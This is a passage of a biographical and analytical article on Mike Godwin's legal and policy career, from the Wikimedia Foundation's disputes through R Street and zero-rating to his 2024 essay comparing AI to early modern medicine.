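This argument is strong against the claim that a mandate would stop piracy, but weaker against the modest claim that a little inconvenience deters casual copying. Godwin reported that DVD sales kept growing after a Norwegian programmer, Jon Johansen, published a way to unscramble the discs. That suggests the studios did not need unbreakable copy protection, but sales could also have kept growing because the broken protection still deterred most people. Godwin also thought the studios had less to fear than record companies, partly because an hour of television made a file at least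 a hundred times the size of a song. He said this held "at least in the short term", and faster connections would weaken it.

Godwin did not want to abolish DRM, and he admitted he had no solution that would satisfy everybody. He suggested that companies selling electronic books should also sell public-domain works in the same formats with the locks turned off. Readers would then see that the restrictions on newer books came from publishers, not the software, and could favour publishers who imposed fewer. This needs no new law, but it assumes that readers will accept one book in place of another. Godwin's own example of a frustrating electronic book was a Stephen King novella that buyers could not print, and an unlocked book by Mark Twain will not satisfy a reader who wants that novella.

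### Defending a site that volunteers write

Florence Devouard, who chaired the Wikimedia Foundation, announced Godwin's appointment as general counsel on 3 July 2007. He was to handle its daily legal needs, coordinate its volunteer lawyers around the world, review its policies and advise its board. Sue Gardner, the executive director, later described the post as having "a bit of a double focus". The general counsel had to share the movement's belief in free access to information and also cover the law of large websites, charities and international transfers. No one could be an expert in all of that, so much of the job was finding the right outside lawyers. This is one reason Godwin's name is often missing from the Foundation's court papers.

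The Foundation runs Wikipedia's servers, but volunteers write the articles, often under pseudonyms. Someone who objects to an article may be unable to identify its writers, so the Foundation is the obvious target for a legal claim. Section 230 stops most such claims, but it did not cover two of the disputes during Godwin's tenure, over copyright and a federal criminal law.

The literary agent Barbara Bauer brought a claim that Section 230 did cover. She sued 22 defendants in New Jersey, including the Foundation by January 2008, over statements that she was one of the twenty worst agents in the business. She complained that Wikipedia had called her "the dumbest of the twenty worst" and had said she had no documented sales. She also said she had told the Foundation that these statements were false and that it had refused to remove them.

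The Wikimedia Foundation replied that other people had written the article, and that under Section 230 a complaint to the host does not make it liable. Outside lawyers and the EFF prepared the motion, and Godwin supplied a sworn declaration about what the article had contained. Based on his declaration, the word "dumbest" seems never to have appeared on Wikipedia. The lawyers also argued that the statements were opinion or exaggeration. That argument is convincing for "dumbest" but much less so for a claim about sales, which can be checked.

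The Digital Media Law Project records that the court dismissed the claim against the Foundation on 1 July 2008 because of Section 230, but allowed Bauer to amend her complaint. "Our ability to offer citizens that platform is what's at stake," Godwin had said in a statement that the EFF released with the motion. If the statement about her sales was false, Bauer would have to pursue whoever had written it. NBC Bay Area's *Wikipedia Cleared of Defamation* reports that Godwin took the matter seriously enough to order that the deleted article not reappear. If so, the Foundation's lawyer made an editorial decision, which Section 230 allows, even though the Foundation's defence was that volunteers wrote the site.

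### The National Portrait Gallery

In March 2009 Derrick Coetzee, an American volunteer, uploaded more than 3,300 photographs of old paintings to Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's library of freely usable media. He had taken them from the website of the National Portrait Gallery in London. The paintings were long out of copyright, but the gallery claimed copyright in the photographs. In July its solicitors threatened to sue him in England unless he removed them.

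American law favoured Coetzee. In *Bridgeman v. Corel* (1999), a federal court held that an exact photograph of a public-domain painting is not original and so gets no new copyright. English courts had traditionally given more weight to skill and labour, and the gallery said its photographers had used plenty of both. But according to *UK public gallery threatens Wikimedian* (Ross, Physchim62 and colleagues, 2009), the gallery's own solicitors acknowledged that no English precedent covered the situation. The gallery also accused Coetzee of breaking its website's terms, copying a substantial part of a protected database and getting round software that showed visitors only a piece of each high-resolution image at a time. The software's maker described it as a viewing tool, not a security system.

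The gallery had spent £1 million digitising its collection and expected to earn more than £339,000 from licensing images in 2008–09. Free high-resolution copies could threaten that income, and the gallery offered to discuss letting Wikipedia use low-resolution ones. However, web licences brought in less than £19,000 a year, and *Further developments in copyright dispute* (Ross, 2009) put all licensing income at only a few percent of the gallery's budget.

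The EFF, which represented Coetzee, asked whether a work must be in the public domain in every country before anyone can post it online. If so, the strictest copyright law in the world would apply to everyone. The gallery answered that Coetzee had copied from servers in Britain and that the images were aimed partly at British users. No court ruled on the dispute. The Digital Media Law Project's *National Portrait Gallery v. Coetzee* (2009) records only correspondence, and no later lawsuit has turned up.

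Godwin's documented role is small. He said the Foundation was in touch with Coetzee and looking for ways to help, and he asked volunteers not to discuss specific responses in public. His colleague Erik Möller wrote the Foundation's public reply.

Even less is known about his part in the 2009 change to Wikipedia's copyright licence. The Signpost's *General counsel Mike Godwin leaves the Wikimedia Foundation* (2010) lists the change among the matters he was involved in, along with new rules on privacy and data retention, but doesn't explain what he did.

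### The FBI seal

In July 2010 the FBI demanded that the Foundation remove the Bureau's seal from Wikipedia, where it illustrated the article on the FBI. David Larson, the FBI's deputy general counsel, gave the Foundation 14 days to comply and mentioned possible legal action, as eWeek's *FBI Threatens to Sue Wikipedia over Seal Use* reports. The Bureau was concerned that a high-quality image would help people misuse the seal, deliberately or by accident.

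Larson cited Section 701 of the federal criminal code, which carries up to six months in prison. It forbids making, selling or possessing a "badge, identification card, or other insignia" of an official design without authorisation. It also forbids photographing or printing a likeness of one.

Godwin replied on 30 July in a letter that the Wikimedia Foundation (2010) published. His argument depended on the words "or other". Courts often apply a rule called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind", under which a general term at the end of a list covers only things similar to the specific items before it. If a sign bans "cars, motorcycles and other vehicles" from a park, a pram is probably still allowed. By the same reasoning, "other insignia" would mean objects that a person can show to claim federal authority, such as badges and identity cards, and an encyclopaedia article cannot be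 used that way.

He supported this with *United States v. Goeltz*, a 1975 appeal decision in which the court said that Congress meant the law to protect the public from any "recognizable assertion of authority with intent to deceive". Godwin added that "problematic", the FBI's word for the image, does not mean "unlawful". Even if somebody used the picture to commit fraud, that would not make the picture illegal.

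The FBI had quoted Section 701 without the phrases that Godwin's argument relied on. In his letter, Godwin called the omission "creative editing" and wrote that the Foundation had to work with the real statute, "not the aspirational version". He also congratulated Larson on his approaching retirement, repeated the *Goeltz* quotation "because I truly love it", and signed off "With all appropriate respect". But he ended the letter with a plain refusal and said the Foundation was ready to argue its view in court. Government Executive's *FBI to Wikipedia* (2010) called the letter "folksy yet sharply worded". The quotable letter was also good publicity, and Godwin had urged readers of *Cyber Rights* to learn how to get their side into the news.

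The FBI had a better case than the letter suggests. Section 701 expressly covers photographs and prints, and it does not require intent to deceive. Its ban on likenesses is meant to reach things that are not badges, which weakens Godwin's contrast between a physical badge and an article. His stronger point is that the likeness must still be of something like a badge or identity card. Whether an agency's seal counts is debatable, since a seal can appear on either.

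The FBI's reading is so broad that a newspaper would commit a crime by printing a photograph of an agent's badge, however innocent its purpose. Courts usually try to avoid such results, particularly when they would punish speech. Cindy Cohn, the EFF's legal director, raised the First Amendment when the dispute became public, according to ABA Journal's *Wikipedia GC Says Threatening FBI Letter Cited 'Aspirational Version' of Law*.

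Godwin had also pointed out that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* website displayed the seal. The Signpost (2010) reported that the image seemed to have disappeared from that site within days. Above the Law's *On Remand* (2014) found the seal still on Wikipedia almost four years later and concluded that the FBI had apparently backed down. No letter withdrawing the demand has turned up, and because the FBI never sued, no court decided between Godwin's reading of the law and the Bureau's.

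### Departure, and the claim about SOPA and PIPA

On 19 October 2010, Sue Gardner announced that Godwin would leave three days later. She called the reason a confidential personnel matter and denied that it involved a disagreement over policy or principle, or any egregious conduct. She said that Godwin had reviewed her statement and agreed to its publication.

Godwin left the Foundation before members of Congress introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), though short biographies often say that he directed its response to the two bills. Senators introduced PIPA in May 2011, nearly seven months after his last day, and SOPA followed in the House that October. The bills would have let the government and copyright owners seek court orders to cut off foreign sites accused of piracy from American users and payments. Wikipedia's English edition blacked out its pages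 for a day in January 2012 in protest.

The claim may still have some basis. In September 2010, while Godwin was general counsel, senators introduced the Combating Online Infringement and Counterfeits Act, a forerunner of PIPA. If he worked on the Foundation's response to that bill, someone could later have replaced its name with those of better-known bills. Gardner said that Godwin would remain available for advice "for many months to come", so the Foundation could also have consulted him about PIPA. No record of either has turned up, and occasional advice would not amount to directing the response.

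## Internews, R Street and later work, including a view on AI

After leaving the Wikimedia Foundation in October 2010, Godwin went to Internews, a nonprofit that supports local news media around the world. The Skoll Foundation lists him as senior policy adviser to Internews's Global Internet Policy Project. According to his R Street staff page, he advised Internews's public-policy partners in "developing and transitional democracies". No record of when he started was found.

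The best-known example is Cambodia, where in 2014 ARTICLE 19, a London free-expression group, obtained a draft cybercrime law that the government had written in secret. EFF (2014) explained that the internet was the country's only uncensored source of news, because other media did not show protests or opposition events. The blogger Ou Ritthy said that he and his friends would be more careful about discussing politics if the law passed, although they had never defamed an official.

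*Politico* reports that Godwin was in Cambodia in 2015 to help activists write their own "internet bill of rights". He started at R Street that January, so he either went in his last weeks at Internews or kept helping after he changed jobs. The text has not turned up, and his contribution to it is unclear.

The campaign did not persuade the government to draft its law in public. Human Rights Watch (2020) obtained a third version, dated 4 August 2020, which officials had not shared with the public or discussed with civil society groups. After he left Internews, Godwin predicted in R Street Institute's *Cambodian Netizens Face New Risks as Government Tightens Online Controls* that suppressing online dissent might backfire by making citizens more aware of their unhappiness.

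### Two titles at R Street

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, announced Godwin as its director of innovation policy and general counsel in its *Scooplet*. He was to start on 26 January and moderate a panel on copyright the same day. The notice has no year, but he joined in 2015, according to a Stanford Law School conference biography.

Godwin was also a distinguished senior fellow at R Street, and the 2018 Stanford biography lists him as both fellow and general counsel. His articles from November 2018 and April 2019 mention only a fellowship, and the Federalist Society calls him a non-resident fellow. He may therefore have given up the staff job before 2020, although the International Center for Law & Economics says he was general counsel until then. R Street now lists him as a former fellow, without dates.

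He wrote a lot for the general press in these years. Slate's *Recently by Mike Godwin* lists 19 pieces between September 2015 and December 2020, on subjects including email privacy, a bill against sex trafficking that he thought would hurt the internet, and the liability shield in Section 230.

### Free Wikipedia and net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike. Wikipedia Zero, which the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2012, was a deliberate exception. Participating mobile carriers let their customers read Wikipedia without using up their data allowance, a practice called zero-rating. The deals involved no payments, and carriers could use Wikipedia's trademarks in their marketing. Other carriers could make the same deal.

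Godwin had left the Foundation by then, but he disclosed his old job when he defended the programme in the R Street Institute's *What the ‘zero rating’ debate reveals about net neutrality*. He wrote it after the FCC adopted net neutrality rules in February 2015. He called free Wikipedia "an unalloyed blessing". He argued that most people in poor countries go online by phone and pay high prices for data, which discourages them from reading Wikipedia and from contributing to it.

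Godwin thought the usual objection to zero-rating, that it lets carriers choose which websites win, did not apply to Wikipedia, because it sells no advertising and lets anyone copy its articles, even for profit. He also expected free access to Wikipedia to increase traffic. Since carriers could not charge the Foundation for this, they would have to build more capacity, which would eventually make a neutral internet easier to provide.

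He was less clear about whether Wikipedia Zero breached net neutrality. In 2015 he was happy to step away from "absolutist arguments" for the principle when Wikipedia's mission required it, which sounds like a justified exception. *Everyone Should Be Getting Wikipedia for Free* (Godwin, 2017) rejected the view that net neutrality requires identical treatment of all content, so Wikipedia Zero would need no exception. People who hold the stricter definition could accept the 2015 argument if the benefits were large enough, but the 2017 argument gives them no reason to change their definition.

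Two groups that usually shared Godwin's aims disagreed with him. Access Now's *Wikipedia Zero and net neutrality* (2014) argued that the absence of cash didn't matter, because the Foundation was compensating carriers with its trademarks. It said free access to a few famous sites would make the big carriers more attractive, and cheap plans covering the whole internet would struggle to compete. New users would get a "walled garden" and might think it was the internet. EFF, his former employer, acknowledged that the Foundation negotiated openly and took no payment, but still called zero-rating "a dangerous compromise". It added that governments can censor more easily when most people use only a few services.

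In April 2015 a critic on a Wikimedia mailing list raised a harder objection with Godwin. If carriers had offered *Encyclopaedia Britannica* free of data charges ten years earlier, the critic argued, readers would have used it because it was free, and Wikipedia might never have attracted enough volunteers to get started. Godwin's point about copying does not resolve this objection, because a new encyclopaedia in a local language could take Wikipedia's text, but its readers would still have to pay for the data.

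Godwin had said there were no facts showing that Wikipedia Zero suppressed competition, but he also had little evidence of its benefits. In 2017 he cited research by Roslyn Layton of Aalborg University, who found that at least 10 million people in developing countries had used free data to look up information about pregnancy and AIDS. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that they went on to use the rest of the internet. Godwin thought Wikipedia's external links would lead them there, but following a link normally uses paid data, which these readers were short of. He did ask American providers to publish figures on whether zero-rating brought more people online.

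Use of the programme was modest by the Foundation's own figures. Internet Policy Review's *When internet access gives net neutrality a beating* quotes Yana Welinder, a Foundation lawyer, as saying that after two years it was available to 350 million people and produced 65 million page views a month. That is about one page view a month for every five people who could have read Wikipedia free.

The Foundation ended Wikipedia Zero in 2018, citing falling interest from users and carriers, cheaper mobile data, and the fact that many people in the target countries had never heard of Wikipedia. Data became cheaper despite Access Now's warning, although it might have become cheaper faster without zero-rating. Godwin had assumed that price was the main thing keeping people from Wikipedia, but for many of them the main obstacle was that they didn't know about it.

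### Treating data companies like doctors

Godwin's other main proposal from these years came from Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, who argued that companies like Facebook should be "information fiduciaries" because users depend on them and cannot easily check what they do with personal data. The law requires a fiduciary, such as a lawyer, to act in another person's interests. Godwin took up the idea in a November 2018 *Slate* article, which *Professional Conduct Standards for Social Media* (Van Horn, 2018) quotes at length.

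A company in this position would have three duties. The duty of care requires it to keep data secure and not harm people by using their data negligently. The duty of confidentiality limits whom it can share the data with, and the duty of loyalty forbids it to profit from the data at the user's expense. In *A Facebook request*, Godwin (2019) extended these duties to people who have never signed up for Facebook, since it collects data on them too.

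Godwin also saw the proposal as a protection against governments. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court let a civil rights organisation withhold its membership list from the state, on behalf of members who would have suffered if their names came out. Godwin thought companies with fiduciary duties might be able to defend their users in court in the same way. In *Our Bipolar Free-Speech Disorder And How To Fix It (Part 3)* (Techdirt, 2018), he added that these companies should have a privilege against routine disclosure of user data, as doctors and lawyers do.

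The idea has another attraction for a free speech lawyer. An ordinary privacy law can conflict with the First Amendment because it restricts what a company may tell others, and Wetmachine's *Information fiduciaries* presents Balkin's theory partly as a way around this conflict. Few people think a lawyer's free speech rights include revealing a client's secrets, so similar limits on a company are easier to defend if it has a similar relationship with its users.

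Godwin thought the companies could act before any legislation. In his 2019 article in the *Los Angeles Times*, he urged them to write their own industry-wide code of ethics, as doctors and lawyers had done in the 19th century, and to hold open forums where governments and the public could criticise it. He expected that law might later back the code. The same year he published *The Splinters of Our Discontent*, a book on how to fix social media and democracy "without breaking them", in the words of its subtitle.

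Van Horn, who opposes imposing such duties by law, liked the voluntary version. Others thought the proposal was too weak. Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, summarised a critique he had written with Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. They agreed that the law should intervene against the big platforms but thought the fiduciary idea was probably flawed beyond repair. In their view, it did little about the platforms' market share or surveillance-based businesses, and it might make people complacent enough to give up on stronger regulation.

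A doctor's duty of loyalty is hard to apply to Facebook. A doctor is normally paid to treat the patient, whereas Facebook earns most of its money from advertisers, who pay it to target ads using what it knows about its users. A strict duty of loyalty could therefore forbid much of its business, while a duty weak enough to permit targeted advertising would change little. Godwin's version would forbid serving false or misleading ads, but it leaves open how far a company may use personal data to target honest ones.

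In the *Techdirt* article, Godwin warned that legal duties to moderate content favour rich companies, because start-ups cannot afford the staff and software. He did not consider whether fiduciary duties would have the same effect.

### The .org sale, TikTok and Anonym

In April 2019 Godwin won election to the board of trustees of the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access and open standards. The society controls the Public Interest Registry, which runs the .org domain used by many charities. That November the board decided to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for about $1.1 billion. Richard Barnes, another trustee, defended the decision on 27 November in CircleID's *Why I Voted to Sell .ORG* (2019), before the January 2020 date that some accounts give for the attempted sale. Barnes called the decision unanimous, which implies that Godwin supported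 it.

The EFF campaigned against the sale alongside organisations with .org addresses. These organisations had reason to worry because the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates domain names, had recently removed the limit on .org prices, and a charity cannot easily abandon an address that its supporters know. Godwin (2020), in *Looking forward to the conversation we should be having*, hoped the debate would move on to larger problems, such as the lack of internet access for nearly half of the world's population, and looked forward to working "shoulder to shoulder" with the critics on these.

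The sale needed ICANN's consent. ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* records that ICANN asked the registry for more information three times and that the registry offered new public-interest commitments. ICANN refused consent on 30 April 2020. ICANN's board found that the deal would create "unacceptable uncertainty" about the registry's future, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Stakeholder feedback and AG intervention halt the sale of .ORG* (2020). The Internet Society now lists Godwin as a former trustee.

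In August 2020 Godwin and the Blackstone Law Group sued the Trump administration on behalf of employees of TikTok, the video app. President Trump had ordered a ban on American transactions with its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and the employees feared that paying their wages would become a crime. Their case was separate from the company's own and concerned whether the government could cut off their pay without due process, regardless of its authority over the app.

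Godwin then worked for TikTok itself as a director in trust and safety, the department that handles harmful content and abuse. His LinkedIn profile lists the job as running from June 2021 to June 2022.

His latest documented post is at Anonym, which he joined in October 2022. Anonym helps advertisers measure whether their ads work without exposing data about individuals, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, bought it in 2024. The International Center for Law & Economics lists him as Anonym's policy and privacy lead, while other accounts list him as trust and safety lead. The centre's biography is weak confirmation because its wording closely matches Wikipedia's. No source dated after the purchase shows whether he stayed. As of July 2026, Reason's author page lists him only as a technology policy lawyer in Washington.

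### AI and the dawn of modern medicine

In 2024 the libertarian magazine *Reason* asked several writers what artificial intelligence most resembles. *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (Brin, Hanson and Godwin) collects their answers, which include nuclear power, science fiction and humanity's own descendants. In *AI Is Like the Dawn of Modern Medicine*, Godwin (2024) chose the early 19th century, when Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* and people found the rapid advances in medical science both hopeful and frightening.

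Godwin argues that anyone could sell medical treatment in this market, and that there were as many quacks as serious doctors. Competition did not drive the quacks out, because patients rarely knew enough to tell the difference. Good doctors responded by demanding scientific training and writing codes of ethics through their professional societies. They knew that medical knowledge would keep changing, so the codes gave them fixed principles to work from. Godwin names four: respecting patients' choices (autonomy), doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (non-maleficence) and justice.

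He thinks AI is still at the earlier stage. Customers cannot reliably tell good AI work from "hallucination", meaning false content that looks trustworthy, and AI also threatens privacy and copyright. He therefore wants an agreed code of ethical AI practice that starts with "first do no harm" and that ordinary people can understand. Once AI practitioners have earned a reputation for following such a code, society can decide "whether—and how—to regulate".

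Godwin gets some of the history wrong. He has Shelley drawing on the beliefs of the surgeon Joseph Lister, who was born nine years after *Frankenstein* came out. That mistake is harmless, but a bigger problem is that the four principles date only from the 1970s. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set them out in a 1979 textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, told patients to obey their doctors promptly, which is close to the opposite of autonomy. The supposedly fixed principles of medical ethics have therefore changed a good deal, and an AI code written now would probably need major revision too. Godwin was more careful in 2019, when he attributed the principles to "modern-day medical ethics" and wanted any technology code to be open to amendment.

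A code also does not solve the problem Godwin starts from, which is that patients cannot tell a doctor from a quack. They cannot tell which of them follows the code either, and the quack can always claim to. Licensing helped because states could stop untrained people from practising. Malpractice suits let injured patients recover damages even before the profession had agreed on its ethics. A Connecticut court upheld a verdict against a surgeon in 1794, half a century before the association's code. Godwin pointed out in 2019 that states made following the codes a condition of a licence, but he does not mention licensing or malpractice in the 2024 essay.

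His order of events still has some merit. A licensing board needs a standard to enforce, and courts in malpractice cases usually ask what a competent doctor would have done, so they too rely on the profession's idea of good practice. Without a similar consensus about AI, regulators may write rules that are vague or quickly out of date. But agreement could take decades, and people harmed in the meantime would need some other remedy. Zach Weissmueller, writing in the same *Reason* collection, proposed light regulation combined with strict liability. Courts could apply strict liability without an agreed code, because it makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was not careless.

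California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Individual companies have written their own codes, but the industry as a whole has not agreed on one.

No newer statement by Godwin on AI has turned up, and in July 2026 the 2024 essay was still the most recent article on his *Reason* page.
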